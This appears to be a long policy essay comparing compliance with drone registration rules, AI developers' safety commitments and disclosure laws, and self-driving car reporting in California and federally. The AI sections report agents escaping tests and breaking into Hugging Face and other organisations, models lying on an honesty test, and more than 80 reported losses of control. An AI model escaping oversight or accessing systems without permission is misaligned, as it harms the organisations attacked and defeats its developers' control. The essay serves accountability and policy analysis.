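European countries also have difficulty counting people who don't register, but their rules differ from the American ones. Britain has required drone operators to register since November 2019. They must renew every year, rather than every three years as in the United States, so people who have given up flying drop off the register sooner. But active owners also have more chances to miss a renewal.

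Britain and the EU also require registration for many small camera drones that American hobbyists can fly unregistered. Since January 2026 the British requirement has applied to camera drones weighing 100 grams or more. The EU has no minimum weight for drones with cameras, though it exempts toys. DJI's Mini 4 Pro, the most common model in ASSURE's latest data, weighs just under 250 grams, so people who fly it only for fun must register in Britain and the EU but not in the United States.

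Britain could have more registrations per person than America simply because its law covers more drones, so comparing the two rates would be weak evidence of which country's drone owners are more law-abiding. A fair comparison would need an independent survey in each country that asked a random sample of people what drones they flew and whether they had registered. Sales figures would be a poor substitute, because they include replacements and drones that people no longer use.

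### What raises compliance

Cost is unlikely to be the main thing that keeps some American hobbyists from registering. The $5 fee covers all of a hobbyist's drones for three years, so making registration free would probably lead only a few more people to register.

Awareness probably matters more. Tens of thousands of hobbyists renewed after their registrations had expired, which suggests that many had forgotten the deadline or hadn't known about it. The FAA already has their email addresses, so it could remind them cheaply, but reminders wouldn't reach owners who had never registered. In DroneXL's view, many hobbyists either don't know about the requirement or don't bother with it, but it doesn't estimate the size of either group.

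The best evidence favours building Remote ID into the drone. By April 2025, about three quarters of the hobby registrations with Remote ID, and 81% of the commercial ones, relied on built-in equipment rather than an add-on module. Most of these owners had complied just by buying a suitable drone and listing it. Built-in equipment requires less effort from the owner, but these figures don't prove that it raised compliance, because many of these owners might have bought a module if they had needed one.

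Software limits can also work better than legal ones. ASSURE found that flights above the legal limit generally stayed below about 1,640 feet, the default maximum in a DJI app. Owners can disable that limit with other software, but apparently few did. In the United States, DJI also blocked flights in many restricted areas until January 2025, when it replaced the blocks with warnings. ASSURE expects more drones to enter restricted airspace as a result. DJI made more than 96% of the drones in ASSURE's latest data, so a design rule that applied only to DJI could affect almost all of them.

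Registration at sale would apply the same idea to the registry. A shop could register the buyer, or the drone's app could block takeoff until the owner entered a valid registration number. The American figures don't measure the effect of either method. Shops would miss second-hand sales and might register the wrong person when the drone was a gift. An app could handle both cases and also ask for a new number when the old registration expired, but it wouldn't work on home-built drones.

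Stronger penalties would probably do little unless pilots thought they might be caught. In a notice about its enforcement in 2025, the FAA listed licence actions against eight drone pilots, or about one in 60,000 of the roughly 482,000 people who held its commercial drone certificate. It also listed a fine of $14,790 for a flight near the Super Bowl in February 2023. These cases involved dangerous or prohibited flights, not just a failure to register. Hobbyists also have less to lose than commercial pilots, because most have no certificate that the FAA can suspend.

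Remote ID could make detection easier, but receivers have a range of about 10 miles at most, and ASSURE found that the country had no unified receiver network. A pilot who wants to avoid detection can also fly a drone that doesn't broadcast. Until detection improves, the FAA will probably raise compliance more with reminders and built-in equipment than with larger fines.

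## How far AI developers keep voluntary commitments and obey disclosure laws

Unlike drone owners, the leading AI developers are few and well known, and governments have lists of which companies signed which commitments. Checking whether a company kept a commitment is much harder, because most of the relevant work happens out of public view.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight promises from 15 companies about their generative AI models, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the promises until laws covered the same issues. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked how well all 16 companies had kept them.

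They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the original text. For the promise to protect model weights, for example, they asked whether a company kept the weights in a secure environment, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it. A company got a point for each question only if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Leaks and press reports didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

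The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, the scores partly reflect the kind of company that signed early rather than the effect of signing.

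| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Protect unreleased model weights | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Attack models in testing to find their weaknesses | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
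| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% |

The 17% for weight security in the paper's abstract reflects a discrepancy over Palantir, which scores zero in the text but full marks in the chart. Weight security has the lowest score either way. The 92% for labelling is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and so passed automatically. The other half averaged 84%.

A company can score low because it disclosed nothing, even if it kept its promise. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies have the strongest reason to stay silent about weight security, because a detailed account of how they guard a model could help a thief. The 23% is therefore weak evidence of how well they protected their weights. They have less reason to stay silent about rewards for reporting flaws, where eight companies scored zero, because a reward can't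 attract outsiders who don't know about it.

A company that promises to report publicly breaks that promise if it publishes nothing. All 16 companies described what their main models could do, which also helps to market them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported the safety evaluations they had run. This is probably the closest the study comes to counting broken promises, though a company could argue that its model was exempt. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September text covered only models more powerful than the company's own best.

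Some scores are probably too generous. All 16 companies got a point for joining a safety forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They doubted whether such vague promises meant much, and recommended that future ones specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

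### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries made a promise that was easier to check. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more companies had joined by then. A safety framework describes how a company will test its models for severe risks, which results would count as dangerous, and what the company would do in response.

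By the following month, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a frontier AI safety policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The 12 include xAI, whose first version was a draft made up largely of placeholders. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded that most of the original 16 signatories had fallen short of their commitments, according to its press release *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), published in Journal of Cyber Policy.

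The number of companies with frameworks then stopped growing. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still had 12 companies in late 2025. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu of China, Mistral of France, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Inflection of the United States. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had written one only for AI that runs on its devices. Williams and Freund also counted 12 companies with frameworks in March 2026, a year after the deadline, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI.

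### Companies that changed or strained their frameworks

Each company wrote its own framework and could therefore change it, as OpenAI did in April 2025. OpenAI had promised not to release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI also moved political persuasion out of the framework and into its terms of service. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that mattered most, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

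Anthropic published the first framework of its kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A year later the company reviewed its own record and admitted some small lapses. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the deadline to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders and called this a minor revision.

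The largest change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That commitment had implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell short. Version 3.0 also turned some planned safeguards, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

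Anthropic gave two reasons for rewriting its safety policy. First, if it paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Second, the old policy gave the company an incentive to conclude that its models were not yet dangerous, because the opposite conclusion would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described the pressure to reach the more convenient conclusion as "enormous", although he didn't think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

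Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. A footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't matching them. The new policy kept the existing safeguards and added regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that the public can't use. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request an outside review of those reports. Still, nobody found out whether Anthropic would have paused. Anthropic said it gave up the promise because its competitors had not made the same one, and that problem affects any voluntary commitment that would make a company fall behind its competitors.

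Two other companies released models that seemed to conflict with rules they had not changed. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes both cases and presents the Midas Project's findings.

xAI published a full framework in August 2025, six months late. It ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models are honest under pressure. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. The company explained that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replied that a model that carries out tasks on its own arguably needs the limit more. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside it.

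The case against Google is weaker. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities. On 12 February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further tests before launch. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the newer model. If Google ran the further tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the update, although the public couldn't read the results at the time.

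### The EU's code of practice

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A developer that refuses to sign must still comply and show it another way. Refusing therefore burdens a company more than ignoring the Seoul promise did.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was among the first signatories. Meta also opposed New York's RAISE Act that year through several industry groups, according to the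 Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025).

Mistral, which had promised a safety framework in Seoul and not published one, also signed the code. The pressure of a binding law may explain why, although a European company with European customers also had commercial reasons to sign. Its signature doesn't show that it has since written a framework, because the code lets companies give the full document to regulators and publish only a summary.

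The act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

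In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, announced that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned two incidents from the summer. In one, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

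The companies may have a defence, because the act exempts some research and testing that takes place before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers these incidents. No fine had followed by early December 2026. The Commission has shown that it is willing to demand information from companies that signed the code, but not yet how it would treat a company that refused to sign.

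### SB 53's first year

California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, published its Frontier Compliance Framework thirteen days earlier (Anthropic, *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, 2025). OpenAI published its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May. This document also serves as the public summary required under the EU code. OpenAI already had its older Preparedness Framework when the law took effect, so the May date alone doesn't show that it was late.

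Nobody can calculate a compliance rate for the whole industry, because California keeps no public list of the developers the law covers. In October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Carnegie expected other major developers to cross the threshold soon.

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have one framework for complying with the law and another that they follow by choice. OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Gallagher criticised Anthropic for this arrangement. In her reading, the compliance document sets out levels of risk but doesn't bind Anthropic to specific safeguards at each level, while the detailed promises remain in the voluntary policy.

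Companies have a reason to replace precise promises with vague ones. California can fine a developer for breaking a precise promise in the developer's legally required framework, but it would struggle to prove that the developer had broken a vague one. If a company keeps nine of ten detailed promises, then replaces them with four vague ones and keeps all four, its compliance rate rises from 90% to 100%, though it may now be doing less.

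The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered a requirement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

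OpenAI denied breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording ambiguous and argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work alone for long periods, and that this one couldn't. But it admitted that it had no definitive test of that ability and had relied on indirect ones. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* added that the company had no definitive proof the model had reached the "high" level. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, had read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them.

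California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the dispute has not been officially resolved. I think the critics had the stronger argument about process, since OpenAI could have clarified the wording before the release. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law, because a court would have to decide what an ambiguous promise required.

### The incidents that the law missed

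A much more serious test came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI made the incident public, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. None of these events triggered SB 53's reporting rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which drew on reporting by Politico. Under the law, a developer that loses control of a model must report it only if someone dies or is injured. A developer must also report a model that deceives it, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

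The public therefore learned about some of the year's most alarming incidents through voluntary disclosure. This supports voluntary schemes, though less than it appears to, because Hugging Face also knew about the attack and could have announced it. According to the attorney general, OpenAI discovered that it had lost control of its agents only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor those models for attempts to break into other organisations' systems. It had lobbied against the law a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

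Nobody outside government knows how many incidents developers have reported under the law, because they file through a confidential portal run by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The office must start publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Even then, a low number wouldn't show that little had gone wrong, because the law's definition of an incident excludes escapes like those OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed.

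The Hugging Face attack also revived the question of whether OpenAI follows its own Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it continues developing a model that reaches the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model behind the attack looked "awfully like" it met the definition of that level, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed. OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached the level. It began rewriting the framework in response to the attack.

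### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September. His office was also monitoring whether the wider industry obeyed California law, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

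On its opening page, California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. An unfair-competition claim can rest on violations of other laws, so SB 53 may still matter in the case. But the choice suggests that the older laws gave Bonta broader grounds to sue. They let him challenge how OpenAI ran its tests, while SB 53 mainly covers what a developer publishes, reports and promises. By early December, he had not announced any penalty under SB 53.

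Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested these claims, and "lost control" could cover anything from a trivial escape to a serious attack. If the number is roughly right, though, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed much less than it knew.

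### Whether the laws changed what companies did

Comparing developers' conduct before and after SB 53 took effect is least useful for judging the law's central requirement, that covered developers publish a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all published frameworks before 2026, and CSIS found that the state measures that became law were the ones that mirrored existing industry practice. If every covered developer published a framework this year, most of them would probably have had one without the law.

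SB 53's effect is hard to isolate because other things changed at the same time. Models became far more capable during 2026, so companies had more dangerous behaviour to report and stronger reasons to worry about lawsuits. The EU gained its enforcement powers in August. OpenAI wrote one document to satisfy both California and the EU, so it is impossible to credit either law alone. Comparing these companies with developers outside SB 53 wouldn't solve the problem, because those developers are mostly smaller or foreign and differ in many other ways.

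SB 53 didn't stop Anthropic from weakening its voluntary promises. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, the company dropped its commitment to pause. This probably broke no law, since Anthropic's legal obligations rested on a separate compliance document. SB 53 also lets a developer change that document if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Johnston described the law as demanding little more than that a developer choose a safety plan, be honest about it and not violate it.

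There is better evidence that legal powers produce information that companies would not volunteer. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the EU documents voluntarily, but regulators still needed to ask for more. In California, the figure of 80 incidents emerged from dealings with an attorney general who could issue subpoenas. These powers depend on officials already knowing that something has gone wrong, so they would have been little use against an escape that neither the developer nor its victim had noticed.

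A better test of SB 53 would be a developer that had never published a framework and then trained a model large enough for the law to cover. If that company published its first framework just before the legal deadline, the law would be the most likely explanation. Six Seoul signatories had published nothing by late 2025. Inflection is the only American company among them, and SB 53 would not require a framework from it unless it trained a far larger model and earned more than $500 million a year.

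## Whether the reports tell regulators anything useful

A company can file every required report and still leave officials with little idea whether its system is safe. Starting in 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report disengagements, the occasions when a car switched from automated to manual driving. The state dropped the requirement in April 2026 because it had learned little from the reports.

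### What companies counted as a disengagement

According to the California State Assembly, a company had to report a switch to manual driving only when its technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Taking the wheel to park for lunch didn't count, but taking over because the car seemed slow to notice a cyclist might, if someone at the company decided that safety had required it.

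Each company made that decision for itself, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019). The state also described the rule inconsistently. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes, the California DMV wrote that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. That is much broader than the definition in the Assembly's paper.

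The reports varied in detail from the start. In the first ones, covering September 2014 to November 2015, Tesla claimed to have had no disengagements and supplied no other data, according to *Autonomous Vehicles*, an early study of the reports. Without the mileage, regulators could not tell whether Tesla's system was reliable or had barely been tested. Google and Mercedes-Benz gave their drivers' exact reaction times, while other companies gave only an upper limit, such as less than a second.

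Companies also explained disengagements in their own words. In 2019 Nullmax blamed "too big rain", according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*. Someone also had to convert the reports into a usable format before anyone could analyse them statistically, a task that *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* (Sinha, Chand and colleagues, 2021) called "cumbersome and time-consuming".

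### Miles per disengagement

The usual summary figure was a company's test miles divided by its disengagements. In 2019 Apple's cars drove 7,544 miles and had 64 disengagements, or one every 118 miles. In 2020 they drove 18,805 miles and had 130, or one every 145 miles. Fortune (2021) said this suggested that the technology had improved. That inference is reasonable if Apple counted disengagements the same way and drove on similar roads in both years.

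Apple had changed how it counted disengagements. Its previous report, which ran to November 2018, gave 871.65 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 1.15 miles, according to AppleInsider. Apple told the DMV that its approach was "conservative" because its system couldn't yet handle all conditions. Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, explained in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* that Apple had counted everything in the first half of the year, even ordinary software warnings, and only significant events after that. The next year's rate was about a hundred times lower. Apple's cars may well have improved, but the new way of counting probably explains much of the drop.

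The reports left out tests in other states. Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on self-driving cars, told The Verge that a company wanting to look better could do "a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and its real testing elsewhere, according to Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy*.

Suppose the cars of Larkspur, the imaginary robotaxi company, have one disengagement every 1,000 miles in the city and one every 10,000 miles on freeways. In its second year Larkspur changes nothing about the software but moves most of its testing out of the city:

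| | City miles | Freeway miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40,000 | 10,000 | 41 | 1,220 |
| Second year | 10,000 | 40,000 | 14 | 3,571 |

Larkspur's figure has almost tripled, although its cars are no better. Outsiders couldn't have corrected for this. Companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out, so outsiders couldn't calculate a separate rate for freeways.

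Cautious test drivers also made a company's figure worse. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, wrote that its drivers sometimes took over out of caution or as a courtesy to other road users, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. A company could have improved its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would have made testing more dangerous.

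Vogt called it a "myth" that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial use, and Waymo also rejected the metric, Claims Journal (2020) reported. Both companies objected despite improving results. Waymo averaged 13,182 miles per disengagement in 2019, up from 5,128 in 2016, and Cruise's figure more than doubled in a year. Yet a year later, Cruise publicized its average of 28,520 miles per "reportable" disengagement in 2020, according to The Robot Report.

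The reports gave regulators some idea of what to ask about. In 2019, for example, Waymo attributed 61 of its 110 disengagements to perception problems, such as failing to detect an object correctly. But disengagement counts are a poor substitute for crash data. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises earlier research that found about one accident for every 178 disengagements. In each of the other 177 cases, the driver may have prevented an accident or there may have been no danger, and the totals don't show which.

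The reports also covered less and less of what the cars were doing. Companies didn't have to report disengagements in cars operating under a deployment permit, so the requirement lapsed just as a company began commercial service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers on board. Publication was also slow: the DMV released the last annual set on 20 February 2026, and it covered driving from as early as 1 December 2024. In the accompanying release, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the California DMV noted that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

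### What California collects now

The DMV ended disengagement reporting on 28 April 2026, explaining that it "did not provide meaningful safety insights." Companies now report monthly or quarterly on several more specific things:

| Report | What companies must report | Permits covered |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
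| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or a person drives it, on the spot or remotely | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | A car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Mileage | All miles travelled | Testing and deployment |
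| Crashes | Crashes that meet the federal criteria, in the federal format | Testing and deployment |

Instruments can record braking and mileage, so those figures should be much easier to compare between companies. A high braking count is not necessarily bad, since a car should brake hard when a child runs into the road. But 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, so the count is worth checking. The rule's speed limit leaves out many city streets, where robotaxis do much of their driving.

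The system-failure report has some of the same problem as disengagement reports. Companies asked for it as a replacement because they didn't want to report routine takeovers. A company must now decide whether its driver took over because of a malfunction or merely to be careful, and it has an obvious reason to say the driver was being careful.

The immobilisation report fills the largest gap. According to the Assembly, driverless cars had often stalled in traffic, but the DMV learned of these incidents only from social media and the news. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority warned that the public was probably reporting only a fraction of them. Most of the public's reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice a stopped car, and many people wouldn't think of calling 911. Companies must now report how many minutes the car was stopped, whether it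 blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether several of their cars stopped at once. That last detail would have been useful in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stopped in the streets.

The DMV could have refused or withdrawn these companies' permits all along, but it still wasn't well informed, because it had asked for the wrong information.

The DMV's new safety-case requirement could have a similar weakness. A company must describe its safety case and explain how the evidence supports it, but it doesn't have to submit all the evidence, which the department thought might be too technical and voluminous. The department can ask for more, but its staff have to recognise from the company's own summary what is missing.

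### What the self-assessments contain

NHTSA's voluntary safety self-assessments give outsiders even less to check. NHTSA describes them as a chance for companies to "showcase their approach to safety" without revealing proprietary information, so they are likely to be promotional. Larkspur could truthfully write that it tests its software in simulation, on private tracks and on public roads, without mentioning how many of those tests its cars failed.

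NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that writing an assessment takes 600 hours, including 90 on the company's testing methods and 25 on cybersecurity. These estimates suggest how much detail the agency expects. Twenty-five hours is enough to summarise a cybersecurity programme, but not to describe it in enough detail for an outsider to evaluate it.

When NHTSA renewed the scheme, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) objected that the agency didn't ask companies how they would collect and share data for independent evaluations, which could "validate or contradict" their safety claims. NHTSA did not change what it asked for.

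State officials use the assessments to brief police and emergency crews, who may need only a plain account of where the cars operate and how they stop. The assessments are much less useful for deciding whether the cars are safe.

### The federal crash reports

NHTSA requires reports of crashes that happen during automated driving or within 30 seconds of it. These reports are better evidence because they concern specific events that other people often witness. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), sets two deadlines for reporting crashes that involve automated driving systems.

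A company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, if any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag inflates, or if a vehicle needs towing. It must report a less serious crash by the middle of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated car was the only vehicle involved, or the automated car hit something. For Level 2 driver assistance, companies report only serious crashes, and towing alone doesn't make a crash serious.

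The reporting deadline runs from when a company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or an unverified complaint. Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully risk penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA wants the reports early, while the evidence is fresh, and accepts that some will be incomplete or wrong. In 2026 it refused to require independent verification first, because that would delay the reports. Instead, it looks for unreported crashes in police reports, news stories and consumer complaints.

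The public version has several defects:

- Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash. A researcher would need all three to work out what went wrong.
- Two companies can report the same crash, and NHTSA can't always match the reports.
- Some companies have labelled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse.
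- A carmaker whose cars transmit crash data automatically will learn of more Level 2 crashes than one that relies on customers to call, so better monitoring can make a company look more dangerous.

The redactions affect state regulators as well as researchers. NHTSA told state officials in 2026 that it could not share the confidential material with them. If a company redacts its account of a crash, a state official deciding whether to suspend the company's cars has to get the account from the company or the police.

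The most serious omission from the crash reports is mileage. Suppose one robotaxi company reports 100 crashes and another reports 10. If the first drove 50 million miles and the second drove one million, the first had 2 crashes per million miles and the second had 10. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that companies don't have to report their mileage or fleet size. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) pointed out in a 2026 study that no other national rule requires companies to report mileage either.

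Commenters asked NHTSA to add mileage to the reports. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency replied that the order was an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a programme for comparing technologies, and that it could request mileage when it investigated a company. This is a fair defence of the order as a tool for investigators, and NHTSA says the Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations. But the public still lacks the figure it most needs, and a company that already counts its miles for California could send NHTSA the total at very little cost.

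*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the disengagement reports and the crash reports both show the problem with using monitoring data to rank companies. Even when each report is accurate, the number of reported events may not measure safety, because it also depends on how much and where a system operates and who decides what to record.

### The 2025 changes to crash reporting

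The version of the order that took effect on 16 June 2025 required less reporting. Companies now have five days, rather than one, to report the most serious crashes. They previously had to report every crash involving an automated driving system, however minor, but no longer have to report one in which another vehicle hits the automated car and causes no more than $1,000 of damage, unless it meets one of the criteria for serious crashes. Generally only one company has to report each crash. NHTSA expects the changes to help cut the total time companies spend on reporting from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

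Some of this did very little harm. NHTSA's staff often didn't follow up for several days anyway, and companies usually contacted them directly about the worst crashes. Duplicate reports had caused confusion and rarely helped an investigation.

Ending the monthly "nothing to report" filings may prove a mistake. A company with no crashes previously had to confirm that in writing, so a company hiding a crash would have had to lie to a federal agency. Now a company that had no crashes and one that failed to report them both send nothing. The new thresholds also make trends harder to read, since reported crashes could fall after June 2025 without the cars becoming any safer.

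### What researchers have learned from the crash data

Crash reports become much more informative when a company volunteers its mileage. Waymo's researchers compared crashes over 7.14 million miles without a human driver with estimates of how often human drivers crash in similar conditions. They found 85% fewer crashes causing injury and 57% fewer crashes reported to the police, according to the Congressional Research Service. A separate study of insurance claims found 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for bodily injury.

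The comparison depended on Waymo's own mileage data and on the choice of human benchmark, so Lin and colleagues call for transparent methods and independent replication where possible. It also applies only to the places and conditions in which Waymo's cars drove.

Deaths are too rare to compare in a study of 7.14 million miles. Templeton puts the American rate at roughly one death per 80 million miles, so human drivers would cause about 0.09 deaths on average over that distance. A robotaxi company with none has therefore shown almost nothing about fatal crashes. Lin and colleagues note that demonstrating a difference in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles. Frequent software updates make this harder, because the cars may drive differently by the end of those miles than they did at the start.

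Companies reported 218 injury crashes and two deaths involving automated vehicles from 2021 to June 2026, according to the Assembly. Of the injury crashes, 183 were minor and seven were serious. These figures are reassuring about the total harm so far, but they don't show which company is safest.

### Whether police can use the drone registry

A drone registration contains almost no information about how safely the drone's owner flies. It is mainly useful for connecting a drone to a person, and its usefulness depends on whether the police can get the information in time.

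In 2024, police generally couldn't look up a drone's owner from Remote ID, the signal that identifies a drone in flight. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Drones* (2024) that the local, state and tribal police it contacted knew little about the signal. An officer who picked up a drone's number had to ask one of 25 FAA agents to identify the owner. Those agents covered the whole country and also helped to investigate drug smuggling by air. They typically replied within 48 hours.

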